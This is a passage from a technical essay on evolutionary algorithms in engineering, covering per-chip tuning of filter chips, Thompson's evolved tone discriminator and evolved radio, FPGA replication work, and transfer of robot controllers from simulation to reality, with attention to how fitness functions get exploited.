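The same gait had to work on thousands of slightly different AIBO robots. Tetsuya Higuchi's group at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) instead gave each mobile phone chip its own settings.

The chip contained an intermediate-frequency filter. A phone converts the signal it receives to a fixed lower frequency, and the filter lets through a narrow band around that frequency and blocks the rest. Higuchi, in *Evolvable Hardware Applications*, writes that phone makers don't allow even a 1% shift in the centre of the band. But the filter relies on amplifiers that turn a voltage into a current, and their strength varied by up to 20%, so no chip met the specification without adjustment.

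A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a filter has four such amplifiers, each must be within 1% of its intended strength, and the errors are spread evenly between 20% too weak and 20% too strong. Each amplifier then has a 1 in 20 chance of being accurate enough. If the errors were independent, all four would be accurate enough in about six chips per million. Amplifiers on one chip tend to err in the same direction, so the real odds would be better, but still poor.

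The usual remedies are to discard bad chips or to use larger components, which vary less but take up more silicon. Higuchi's group made the amplifiers adjustable instead. A string of bits stored on the chip sets each amplifier's bias current, the steady current that controls its strength. Before a chip ships, a computer loads a string into it, measures the filter's response and scores the result. The genetic algorithm then breeds better strings for that chip.

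Take two imaginary chips. The amplifiers on chip A came out 8% too weak and those on chip B 12% too strong.

| | Strength as made | Correction it needs | With its own correction | With the other chip's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 8% low | +8.7% | On target | 18% low |
| Chip B | 12% high | -10.7% | On target | 22% high |

No single setting suits every chip, so a designer who uses one for the whole production run will always lose some chips. When each chip gets its own setting, the search measures and corrects the differences between chips. Each filter's settings depend on the quirks of one chip, as Thompson's tone discriminator did, but this does no harm because nobody copies them to another chip.

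Higuchi gives the yield after tuning, which is the share of chips that meet the specification, as 90% in one place and 100% in others. The figures might come from different batches, but he doesn't explain. Both are far above the yield before tuning, which was zero. Hill climbing reached only 65%, because it can get stuck at a setting where every small change makes the response worse, even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. Higuchi also claims that the filter takes up 60% less space on the chip and uses 40% less power.

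The method has another advantage, which has little to do with evolution. The score comes from the same measurement that decides whether the chip is good enough to sell, which leaves little room for a specification gap. If the search fails on a chip, testing reveals this immediately and the company loses only that chip. When an evolved design is used in every unit, a hidden flaw would affect them all.

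However, the factory tunes the chip only once. The settings then have to remain good enough as the phone gets hot or cold, its battery runs down and its parts age. Higuchi reports no measurements over a range of temperatures or after years of use.

He writes that phones had contained the chip since December 2001, but he doesn't name the phones, give the number sold or report how the chips performed in them. This is a developer's own record and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but it is a single line in a set of slides.

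### What individual tuning costs

Manufacturers didn't always tune each unit, mainly because of the cost. According to AIST Today (2003), the institute's magazine, chip makers had made only limited use of tuning after manufacture because it added work and because the time needed grew exponentially with the number of places to adjust. With ten possible settings at each place, three places give a thousand combinations and ten places give ten billion. A genetic algorithm helps because it tries only a tiny fraction of them.

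At five seconds per chip, a million mass-produced chips would keep one tester busy for 58 days. Susa, Murakawa and colleagues worked on reducing tuning time for digital chips in *Speeding Up Technique for Post-fabrication Clock-timing Adjustment of Digital LSIs*. Their simulation suggested that they could tune a practical circuit with 1,031 flip-flops (elements that each store one bit) in several seconds.

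The digital version corrects timing. A clock signal triggers each part of a chip to store a result, and a part that receives the signal too early stores a wrong value. Takahashi, Kasai and colleagues, in *A Post-Silicon Clock Timing Adjustment Using Genetic Algorithms*, added adjustable delays to correct this and raised the clock frequency of experimental chips by up to 25%. Higuchi's slides show that, for one of the designs, no chips worked at 1.25 GHz and 0.8 volts before tuning and all of them did afterwards. The yields in the slides change in steps of 10%, which suggests the group tested only about ten chips. These were laboratory results, so they don't add to the product record.

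The group also built a chip that learns to control an artificial hand from its user's muscle signals, which differ from person to person. Kajitani (2002), in *Development of the Evolvable Hardware LSI Chip*, refers to "proven industrial potential", which is not evidence of sales.

The group also developed a method for compressing images for printing. A program predicts each dot from other dots near it, and a genetic algorithm picks which dots to use for that image. Higuchi reports that the method shrank a European newspaper page by a factor of about 61, compared with 42 for an older standard, JBIG1. The group proposed the method to the International Organization for Standardization as an amendment to JBIG1's successor. The compression is lossless, so a poor choice by the algorithm makes the file larger but doesn't damage the picture.

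### The nose of the N700

The N700 Shinkansen has run between Japanese cities since 2007. *N700 Series Shinkansen*, an unsigned enthusiasts' page on japantrains-live, credits a genetic algorithm with refining the train's nose from that of the older 700 series. In the online thread *why are shinkansen noses so weird looking daddy*, a contributor with a background in machine learning traces the claim to a press release from JR Central, the railway company that developed the train with JR West. Web Japan (2017) reports only that the developers used "a method of aircraft design" for the first time on the N700.

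A forum post about a press release is not enough to confirm the claim, though it may well be true. It is also unclear which features of the nose the algorithm chose and how much the engineers changed them afterwards. Unlike AIBO and the filter chip, the N700 is therefore not a confirmed case.

A train's nose would be a sensible use of an evolutionary algorithm, because the shape has to meet several requirements at once. A train entering a tunnel pushes a pressure wave ahead of it, which can come out of the far end as a bang. Miyachi, Okubo and Kikuchi (2023) write in *Reducing Micro-pressure Waves Using Train Nose Optimization Based on Linear Acoustic Theory* that engineers have optimised nose shapes against these waves for several decades. A longer nose can improve the airflow, but an engineer interviewed by Osaka University (2016) says it leaves less room for seats. He adds that a shape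 that works well at the front can create vortices and a lot of drag when the same car is at the back. A fitness function that scored only the leading car would not measure that drag.

The testing is somewhat better documented than the algorithm. Watanabe (渡邉, 2009) states in a JSME conference abstract, *JR 東海・小牧風洞における高速車両の開発*, that JR Central developed the N700 using a low-noise wind tunnel at its research centre in Komaki, which opened in 2002. JR Central's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes the company's general routine, in which engineers go from simulation to a large test facility and then to trials on real lines. The N700 probably went through something similar, but this description doesn't show which tests the nose passed.

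永瀬 (Nagase) reports in *新幹線 超高速と環境との調和* that a Hitachi designer still considered physical tests necessary despite progress in computing. For the earlier 300 series, Hitachi put an entire car body into a tank and repeatedly changed the air pressure around it, reproducing 15 years of wear in three months.

By 2018 the N700 family had been in service for eleven years, and *Japan’s Shinkansen Moving On to the Next Generation* (2018) counts the improved N700A among the trains that formed the backbone of the country's high-speed network. The train's good record is little evidence of the algorithm's merit, because a nose that had been through wind tunnel tests and track trials would probably have been safe whether a person or an algorithm first proposed it.

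### Why successes are easier to find

The AIBO paper and Higuchi's slides report no recalls, withdrawals or failures during customer use. This is weak evidence that nothing went wrong, because neither gives any results from after the sale. The people who wrote them had also built the products and wanted others to adopt the method, and the AIBO sales figure comes from a prize application.

Companies also drop bad designs before anyone outside hears of them, so nobody can work out a success rate from published products without knowing how many attempts failed. For example, if 20 companies tried evolutionary design, 15 dropped the result during testing, and three of the remaining five published a paper, a reader would find three successes and no failures, although three-quarters of the attempts had failed. These numbers are invented, and the real failure rate could be much higher or lower.

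The bias isn't total, since Hornby and colleagues describe the dragging leg, the lucky scores and the gaits that worked badly on other robots. But they present these as problems on the way to a gait that Sony sold. If the quality assurance department had rejected that gait, they might still have published the method, but they would probably have had less to say about customers. An engineer whose design was rejected would have had less reason to write a paper at all.

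Failures after the sale would also be hard to trace. An owner whose robot dog fell over on a thick rug might blame the rug rather than the dog's gait, and someone with poor phone reception would be unlikely to suspect the bias currents in a filter. Comparing return rates for products with and without evolved parts would be far more informative than another report of a success.

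## Laboratory experiments: circuits evolved on real chips

In a laboratory, researchers can keep a circuit at a fixed temperature for weeks or swap its transistors to see what happens, which they can't do with a customer's phone. Adrian Thompson evolved his tone discriminator in a laboratory at the University of Sussex in the 1990s. Some retellings say that it worked only at laboratory temperature or only on one chip, but his own measurements showed a weaker dependence on both.

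### The tone discriminator

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how Thompson evolved a circuit directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit can be changed by loading a new string of bits. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 64 rows of 64 cells. Each cell could perform a simple logic function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 by 10 corner. Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so a whole circuit took 1,800. No string of bits could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

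The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. With a clock, the task would be easy, because the circuit could count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. A signal crosses a cell in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, more than 200,000 times as long. Thompson writes that many people thought the task would be impossible. He meant it as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, and did not plan to use the circuit in a product.

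The algorithm started with 50 random strings. It copied the best circuit unchanged into each new generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. The top circuit was likely to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. The chance of crossover was 70%, and mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string.

To score a circuit, the computer loaded it into the chip and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in random order. An integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect the ranking, the score was

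| k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The upright bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so a circuit could output a high voltage for either tone as long as it output a low one for the other. The table shows this with rounded, invented voltages.

| Circuit's behaviour | Average output, 1 kHz | Average output, 10 kHz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
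| Always high | 5.0 V | 5.0 V | 0 V |
| Copies its input | 2.5 V | 2.5 V | 0 V |
| Mostly high at 1 kHz, copies at 10 kHz | 4.0 V | 2.5 V | 1.5 V |
| High at 1 kHz, low at 10 kHz | 5.0 V | 0 V | 5.0 V |
| Low at 1 kHz, high at 10 kHz | 0 V | 5.0 V | 5.0 V |

The third row matters most for the search because a half-finished circuit gets a partial score, so selection can improve it. In earlier experiments, Thompson checked only whether the output was above or below the logical 1 threshold, and those experiments failed.

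The constants k₁ and k₂ fixed a small gap in the specification. The integrator gave slightly different readings for the two tones, even when a circuit just copied them. With both constants set to 1, these useless circuits earned a small reward, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson therefore measured the difference and set k₁ to 1/30,730.746 and k₂ to 1/30,527.973, so that a copying circuit scored zero.

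The score could also miss short errors because it relied on averages. A false spike lasting a millionth of a second changes the average over half a second by at most two parts in a million, and the integrator could only resolve about 15 parts in a million. Thompson also monitored the output on an oscilloscope throughout the experiment, which let him see errors that hardly affected the score.

The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best one was mostly copying its input. By generation 1,100, it held a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone. By generation 1,400, strange waveforms had replaced this steady output, but they eventually led to a better circuit. By generation 2,800, the output had reversed to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. At generation 3,500, the output looked perfect in the oscilloscope photograph,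 but occasional spikes remained until about generation 4,100.

Thompson chose the best circuit from generation 5,000 as the final one. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations of 50 circuits add up to about two weeks of testing, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks. He worked on another project during that time, so he counted the human time as zero.

### Cells without a connection

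Thompson then tried to find out which of the 100 cells the final circuit needed. He first traced every path of wires and cells that led to the output and removed everything else from the diagram. About half of the cells and wires remained.

Next, a program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell fixed and tried another. The program sometimes fixed several cells whose individual effects were too small to measure but that together made the circuit noticeably worse. In those cases, Thompson himself watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to look for rare spikes.

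The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Some of them had no path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. For most of these cells the effect was small, either unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. One cell in the bottom right corner also had two live connections running through it. Holding its logic function constant severely degraded the circuit, although the function's output was not connected to anything.

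The grey cells must therefore have affected their neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. Thompson suggested that they might have disturbed the shared power supply, so that one cell's activity slightly changed the voltage reaching the next. He also suggested electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing signal in one conductor induces a small signal in another nearby. He didn't establish which, if either, was responsible.

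In *Creatures from primordial silicon*, a New Scientist article that later retellings cite, Davidson (1997) writes that the circuit "stopped working" when Thompson disconnected these cells. This is nearly true of the cell in the bottom right corner, but it exaggerates the effect of those in the top left. Davidson also describes five such cells as additional to the 32 essential ones, and at least one retelling has added the numbers to get 37. Thompson's count of 32 seems to include them.

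### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

During the search, the temperature of the chip's case was 31.2 °C, give or take 5 degrees. Thompson later warmed the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening all the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip.

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperatures met during evolution | Correct for both tones |
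| 43.0 °C | Output for 10 kHz dropped briefly to 0 V now and then |
| 23.5 °C | Output for 1 kHz jumped briefly to 5 V now and then |
| Different region of the same chip | Score of the best circuit fell by about 7% |
| Different region, after 100 more generations | Perfect performance again |

The circuit depended on temperature because it had no clock. Its timing came only from the natural behaviour of its components, whose resistance, capacitance and delays change with temperature. At 31.2 °C, the output was steadily high for any tone above 4.5 kHz and steadily low for any tone below 1.6 kHz. Between those frequencies, it flickered. Warming or cooling the chip shifted this range until it reached one of the two test tones.

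So the circuit still partly worked outside its 10-degree range. At both of the other temperatures, the output was right most of the time, and equipment that averaged it over a short period could probably have told the tones apart. Thompson made detailed measurements at only three temperatures, so exactly where the errors begin is uncertain.

Davidson writes that the circuit "only works over a 10 °C range". This is right if "works" means "works perfectly", but many readers would think the circuit fails completely outside that range. His practical objection is still good. He notes that ordinary microprocessors typically work between -20 and 80 °C, and that a circuit with its own temperature controller would no longer be a cheap, low-power device.

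The 7% drop after the move to another region is a loss of score, not the share of tones the circuit got wrong. Davidson describes the moved circuit as unreliable, so it probably made brief errors. Another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new region. When Thompson moved the newly adapted population back to the original region, the best circuit again got worse and a different one worked perfectly.

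That is reassuring for someone who can keep a population of 50 circuits and test them all on each new chip, but a manufacturer who copied one winning string into every chip would get the 7% loss or worse. The extra 100 generations would have taken about seven hours at Thompson's speed. Tuning every unit can be practical, as it was for Higuchi's filter chips, but only when it takes seconds.

None of these tests used a second chip. Thompson discussed in the paper whether the circuit would work on another one, since every chip has slightly different delays and capacitances, and used the second region as a partial answer. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021) correctly says that he predicted some degradation on another chip. The Sussex researchers later loaded the circuit onto a different, nominally identical FPGA, and its performance degraded. They gave no figure for the loss in their general account,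 but this is a weaker claim than the popular one that the circuit worked on only one chip in the world.

### How much of the circuit can anyone understand?

Thompson told Davidson in 1997 that he didn't have "the faintest idea" how the circuit worked. By 1999 he and his Sussex colleague Paul Layzell understood much of it.

They first drew the working cells as an ordinary logic diagram with roughly three parts. Parts A and B contained feedback loops, and part C held the output steady. Whenever the input went high, a chain of gates broke the loops in A and B. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever arrives at the other. Within about 20 billionths of a second, A and B stopped changing, and C was static too.

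The input stayed high for about 500 microseconds in each pulse of the slow tone and 50 microseconds in each pulse of the fast one. The circuit settled on the correct output within 0.2 microseconds after the input fell. Its response depended on how long the pulse had lasted, although the logic had apparently been inactive during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They routed internal signals to an outside pin one at a time and saw no activity, although the extra connection sometimes stopped the circuit from working. They also built a detector from two of the FPGA's cells to catch pulses too short to see from outside, but it detected none.

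They then tried to reproduce the circuit outside the FPGA. A digital simulation never performed the task, even when they varied the delays and stray capacitances. A version built from separate small chips didn't work either. The circuit therefore seemed to depend on a physical property of the FPGA that neither copy had.

The most useful clue came from the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its parent always oscillated at the lower rate, yet the two had the same logic diagram. They differed only in details that shouldn't affect the logic, such as where a cell took an input it didn't use.

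Thompson and Layzell concluded that the pulse's length changed some starting condition in part A, and that parts B and C turned the resulting difference in oscillation into a steady output. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but couldn't confirm it.

The researchers made more progress with the grey cells. All of these lay on or next to the paths that carried signals from part A to parts B and C, and the delays on those paths were critical. When the researchers varied the delays in a simulation of B and C, the results looked much like those of interfering with the grey cells. The cells had therefore probably been adjusting the timing of the signals.

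Even this partial explanation was useful for engineering. A five-second test can't show how a circuit behaves over a year, and some systems with feedback run normally for a long time before suddenly changing. Much longer tests would make the search too slow. But the analysis showed that the input reset the whole circuit to the same logical state in every cycle, so Thompson and Layzell judged a delayed failure of that kind highly unlikely. The reset gives no protection against changes in temperature or differences between chips.

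Researchers disagreed about whether engineers needed such an explanation. Peter Thomson of Napier University told Davidson that engineers in industry might distrust devices that nobody could explain. Pierre Marchal, of the Swiss Centre for Electronics and Microtechnology, replied that nobody tests every possibility inside an ordinary microprocessor either. Marchal and Inman Harvey of Sussex agreed that thorough testing under all likely inputs and conditions would be enough.

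I think Marchal's comparison is only partly convincing. Ordinary chips also contain bugs, but their designers follow rules that keep small differences in temperature or manufacture from changing the logic. An unconstrained circuit isn't designed under such rules, so the engineer has to test it under many more conditions and may not know which ones to include.

### Scoring on several chips

In the original paper, Thompson proposed a remedy in which a computer would load each candidate into about ten FPGAs of the same type. The chips would come from different batches, so that they differed as much as possible. Small heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and they would run at a range of permitted supply voltages. The computer would score each candidate on how well it performed under all the conditions. This would take no longer than testing on one chip, because all the chips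 could run at once.

Testing each circuit on several chips is the same remedy as adding a wet floor to the warehouse cart's tests. A circuit that relies on a quirk of one chip would lose to one that scores well on all of them. This works even if the researchers haven't noticed the quirk or don't know its cause.

However, the method tests only a sample of conditions. Ten chips and ten temperatures make 100 combinations, and a set-up that holds each chip at one temperature tests just ten of them. A circuit could work on chip 3 when hot and chip 7 when cold but fail with the temperatures swapped. For this reason, Thompson accepted that success was not certain. An engineer would need to test the winning circuit on another chip that was not used in the search.

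By the time Davidson interviewed him, Thompson was planning to use five FPGAs and to include temperature in the score. If that failed, he would add a clock without requiring the circuits to use it. He called the resulting apparatus the "Evolvatron". *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes it as an artificial environment that exposed circuits to controlled conditions during evolution to make the final circuit more robust.

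The work led to *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998), and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) continued it. Whitley and colleagues cite the 1998 paper for the conclusion that the conditions during evolution are critical to whether the final circuit keeps working. They describe the Evolvatron as an attempt and don't say how many chips or what range of temperatures the resulting circuits could handle, so their account supports the reasoning behind the method better than it supports the claim that the method worked.

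The Sussex group wanted robust circuits but was reluctant to give up unusual designs. Making evolution follow the digital designer's rules would be the simplest way to get robustness and would make circuits more predictable, but it might exclude the designs that made evolution worth trying. Thompson (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, hypothesized that conventional methods work in restricted regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it. Testing under varied conditions keeps the unusual designs available and removes those that fail.

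Another approach is to redesign the circuit when it stops working. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes electronics that would reconfigure themselves during operation, for spacecraft that might encounter temperatures below -220 °C or above 470 °C. This suits a remote spacecraft because nobody can replace its chips. But the equipment that runs the search and measures the results must also survive the temperature, and the spacecraft must work without the circuit until the search finds a new one.

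### The evolved radio

The tone discriminator used unexpected properties of its chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a later attempt to evolve an oscillator, which produced circuits that picked up and used radio waves from nearby computers.

Layzell had built the hardware, which he called the evolvable motherboard, partly because FPGAs were awkward to study. *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (Layzell, 1998) explains that a researcher can't choose an FPGA's basic components and can reach only a small part of it with test equipment. His board used a grid of electronic switches to connect whatever components he plugged in. For the oscillator, he plugged in ten transistors.

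An oscillator produces a repeating signal, in this case at 25,000 cycles a second. Designers usually set its timing with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor, but large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip. Bird and Layzell explain that the aim was to reach a precise frequency without capacitors.

Transistors connected at random hardly ever oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if it was just noise. For a signal above 60 cycles a second, the score was

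a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here *a* is the output's average strength, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The fraction compares the lowest and highest frequencies in 20 samples, so it equals 1 for a perfectly steady signal and falls as the frequency varies more. When the frequency was 60 cycles a second or lower, the score was just *a*.

The formula could reward a receiver because the score depends on the signal at the output, regardless of where that signal came from. Two invented signals show this. A steady oscillator at exactly 25,000 cycles a second has a fraction of 1 and a bracket of 25,000, so the frequency part of its score is 25,000*k*. A circuit that generates no signal of its own might instead amplify an outside signal that averages 24,000 cycles a second and wanders between 22,000 and 26,000. Its fraction is 0.85 and its bracket is 24,000,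 so the frequency part of its score is about 20,300*k*, or 81% of the perfect value.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These signals were stable enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to earn a good score. Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

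The copper tracks on the circuit board had acted as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very weak signal could affect the circuit. In many of the non-oscillating circuits, the output voltage also rose when someone brought a hand close, and it stayed high until the person moved away or touched something earthed.

Layzell had already guarded against one outside signal, the 50-cycle hum of Britain's mains electricity. He set the limit at 60 cycles a second so that a circuit wouldn't be rewarded for picking up the hum. This precaution was sensible, but it didn't cover every outside signal. Testing in a shielded room, or with the computers moved further away, would have been a more general defence because it wouldn't have required predicting the frequency of the interference.

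Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) gave the story its popular form. The post correctly explains that a track on the board served as the aerial. The circuits only amplified a nearby signal, though, whereas "invented the radio" suggests a set that someone could tune to a station. Selection kept the circuits connected to the track because they scored better. The post makes this process sound more mysterious than it was by saying that nobody knew how the circuit "figured out" that the track would work.

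The researchers found in bench tests that the radio had failed as an oscillator. Bird and Layzell were more interested in its implications for sensors. They compared it to a device that the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. In Pask's device, threads of iron grew between electrodes in a chemical solution. He gave it more current when it did what he wanted, and within about half a day it could distinguish a 50-cycle tone from a 100-cycle one.

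They argue that in both cases the device acquired a sensor nobody had specified. A simulator could hardly have produced the radio, because its programmer would have had to include the computers' radio waves and the board's sensitivity to them. This is an advantage of evolving hardware for research on new sensors, but a drawback when an oscillator has to work in another building.

The successful oscillators also depended on their particular transistors. When the researchers replaced these with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found that some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as a path to earth. He confirmed this explanation by adding a resistance to a simulation in place of the oscilloscope, which made the simulated circuit work.

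In another case, some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the researchers reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off, so they didn't need the iron. Unplugging it had apparently stopped them by causing a tiny disturbance in the power supply. In further tests, they wouldn't start if the computer set the board's switches in a different order. They probably depended on some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that only the original order produced.

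### The experiments on newer chips

This line of research slowed sharply when Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 family of chips, which included the one Thompson used. Whitley and colleagues explain that the meaning of the configuration bits in the successor chips was secret, so researchers couldn't evolve the bits directly. Engineers later worked out the format used by the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern FPGA, which made the old experiments possible again.

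Before evolving anything, Whitley and colleagues measured how much individual chips differ. They hand-designed a simple oscillator, a loop of cells each triggering the next, and loaded it onto four boards at the same room temperature.

| Board, slowest first | Frequency | Faster than board 4 by |
|---|---|---|
| Board 4 | 9.365 MHz | – |
| Board 1 | 9.503 MHz | 1.5% |
| Board 3 | 9.538 MHz | 1.8% |
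| Board 2 | 9.912 MHz | 5.8% |

Evolution did not cause these differences, since a person had designed the circuit and all four boards received the same bits. A clock would hide them, but they can affect an unclocked circuit that needs two signals to arrive at the same moment.

The differences between chips also make it harder to speed up the search. Loading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds. Splitting the population among several boards would save time, but a circuit on board 2 might then outscore a better one on board 4 only because the boards differ. Thompson's plan avoids this by testing every circuit on every chip, which makes the scores fairer but doesn't speed up the search.

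The group then evolved circuits using 96 of the chip's logic blocks, with a limited set of connections and no clock. The first task was to produce a large change in voltage. The score was the average difference between consecutive voltage readings in a series of 500, so it depended on how often the voltage changed as well as how far. A wave that rises slowly from 0 to 1,000 units and falls back once during the 500 readings scores only about 4, while one that jumps between 0 and 1,000 at every reading scores about 1,000. The score improved over 100 generations, which was enough to show that the method worked on the new chip.

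The second task was to produce pulses at a set frequency. A microcontroller counted how often the output rose past 2.0 volts in one second, and the score was 1 divided by the difference between the count and the target. A circuit scored 1 if it missed by one pulse, 0.25 if it missed by four, and 0.01 if it missed by 100. The best circuit's score rose to about a quarter of the maximum over 70 generations and reached the maximum about five generations later.

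On an oscilloscope, the circuit's output didn't look much like an oscillator's. It stayed high most of the time and dipped at irregular intervals, and the counter registered a pulse each time the voltage rose again. Whitley and colleagues found that the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 pulses a second, so a circuit that received the top score of 1 in one second might have received 0.01 in another.

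This was a specification gap, because the score rewarded the right number of rising edges in one second, regardless of their spacing. The group suggested that longer tests might produce steadier circuits. They also mentioned the steep scoring formula and the size of the chip's components as possible causes, but didn't test any of these explanations. Scoring the intervals between pulses would address the irregular timing more directly, since unevenly spaced pulses can still give the right count in a longer test.

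The researchers loaded the evolved circuit onto three other boards of the same type. On two, it produced no measurable output. On the third, it produced a stronger signal at a completely different frequency, about 30,000 cycles a second. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments for the popular idea of a circuit that works on only one chip, but it comes from a different circuit, about 25 years after Thompson's. The test also covered only one circuit, which already behaved erratically on its original board, so the result doesn't show how often evolved circuits fail to transfer.

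Temperature also had a large effect. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output dropped to zero. The output returned to normal when the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7 °C, the circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until the chip had warmed to nearly its usual temperature. These tests were much further from the conditions in which the circuit evolved than Thompson's tests with a light bulb and open windows, so they don't prove that the newer circuit was more sensitive than his.

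Whitley and colleagues published their code and tutorials so others could repeat the work on inexpensive boards. They were also trying to recreate the tone discriminator, which takes much longer to evolve than the circuits they had already made. If they succeeded, researchers could load the same evolved string onto dozens of chips and measure how many still distinguished the tones.

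## Transfer trials: robot controllers moved from simulation to the world

The computer scored each version of Thompson's tone discriminator by running it on a real chip. But a robot controller evolved in simulation usually runs on the robot only after the search has finished, following hundreds of thousands of simulated tests. In a transfer trial, engineers load the finished controller onto the robot and check whether it still works.

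### Why a good controller fails on the robot

Every simulator has errors, and selection favours controllers that benefit from them, so the winner tends to depend on those errors. Some are bugs, like the number overflow that rewarded evolved aircraft brakes, but leaving a delay out of the simulation can be enough.

In *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, Garvie, Flascher and colleagues describe a small wheeled robot that looked for a coloured target. Its camera images arrived about 600 milliseconds late, and the first simulator didn't model this delay properly. By the time the real robot detected a landmark, it had already turned past it.

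Suppose two controllers spin on the spot until they see the target and then drive at it. One turns at 120 degrees a second and the other at 20 (these speeds are invented). In a simulator that leaves out the robot's 0.6-second image delay, both stop facing the target. The fast one finds it within 3 seconds and the slow one within 18, so the fast one scores better and spreads through the population. On the robot, the fast one turns another 72 degrees before the image arrives and drives off in the wrong direction. The slow one overshoots by only 12 degrees and can probably correct itself.

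Picking the slow controller by hand could also have failed. In the same trials, the wheels didn't turn for motor commands below 5, on a scale that went up to 20, so controllers that explored slowly in the simulator stood still on the floor.

Adding random noise to a simulator to prepare controllers for the real world can make them less likely to work there. Jakobi and colleagues evolved obstacle-avoiding and light-seeking controllers for a small two-wheeled robot, the Khepera, under different levels of simulated noise. Jakobi later explained that, when the simulator was much noisier than the robot, some controllers came to rely on the noise, so they scored reliably in simulation but failed badly in reality. For example, random jolts could free a simulated robot from a corner where a real one would stay stuck.

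Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful transfer. Some compare a controller's score in simulation with its score on the robot, while Jakobi asks only whether the robot does the task. A robot that reaches its target every time but takes 20% longer than in simulation would lose score on the first measure but still pass Jakobi's. A user would mostly care about Jakobi's measure, but it depends more on the experimenter's judgement.

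### Evolving on the robot itself

The obvious remedy is to evolve controllers on the real robot, as Hornby's group did with the AIBO gaits. The main drawback is the time it takes. Jakobi cites an experiment by Floreano and Mondada in which a real Khepera took 65 hours to evolve driving without collisions, over 100 generations of 39 minutes each. A harder behaviour might need thousands of generations. Somebody also has to keep the robot powered, return it to its starting place and repair it when constant battering breaks something.

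Controllers evolved on real equipment aren't always robust. A group at the University of Sussex evolved controllers on a gantry, a frame that moved a camera around a black-walled arena as if it were a small wheeled robot. The controller had to steer towards a white paper triangle and not a white square. After about 36 hours of evolution, the best controllers were about 80% reliable, but they failed if someone opened the laboratory blinds during the day or set the overhead lights differently.

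The group then hung lamps that flashed at different rates over the arena, which the laboratory called the "disco lights". The old controllers, which had been evolved without a simulator, failed completely under these lights because the search had scored them under too narrow a range of lighting. The warehouse cart had the same problem with the wet floor.

### Modelling only what the behaviour needs

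In 1996, Matarić and Cliff argued that more complicated robots would need more complicated simulators, until building and running the simulator took longer than testing on the robot. Jakobi, who wanted to keep the speed of simulation, replied that a simulator can be crude if the controllers can't rely on the crude parts.

In his method, the minimal simulation, the programmer first chooses a small set of real effects that are sufficient for the task, such as how the wheels respond to commands. The programmer models these roughly and varies them a little from trial to trial, so that a controller has to tolerate the model's errors. The rest of the simulator is filler, which the programmer varies so much between trials that any controller relying on it scores badly in some of them.

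The variation has to happen between trials because controllers can evolve to rely on noise that is present in every trial. Suppose a real sensor returns values from 0 to 13, but the programmer doesn't know how they are spread. If the simulator always returns 7, controllers can evolve to rely on 7. If it returns evenly spread noise in every trial, they can rely on that pattern. Jakobi's remedy is to use a constant in one trial, noise in another and a different range in a third, so that only the limits of 0 and 13 stay the same.

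He tested the method on a Khepera in a T-shaped maze. As the robot drove up the stem of the T, a lamp shone on it from the left or the right. At the junction it had to turn towards the side where the light had been, so it needed some form of memory.

Jakobi's simulator represented the T-maze as two separate straight corridors. The robot drove down the first, and then the program moved it to the middle of the second and turned it 90 degrees, so that it faced a wall with open space on both sides, as it would at a real junction. Behind the robot, the simulator had a solid wall where the real maze had the opening it had come through, so Jakobi made the sensors return high, low or random values for that part of the wall, depending on the trial. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers.

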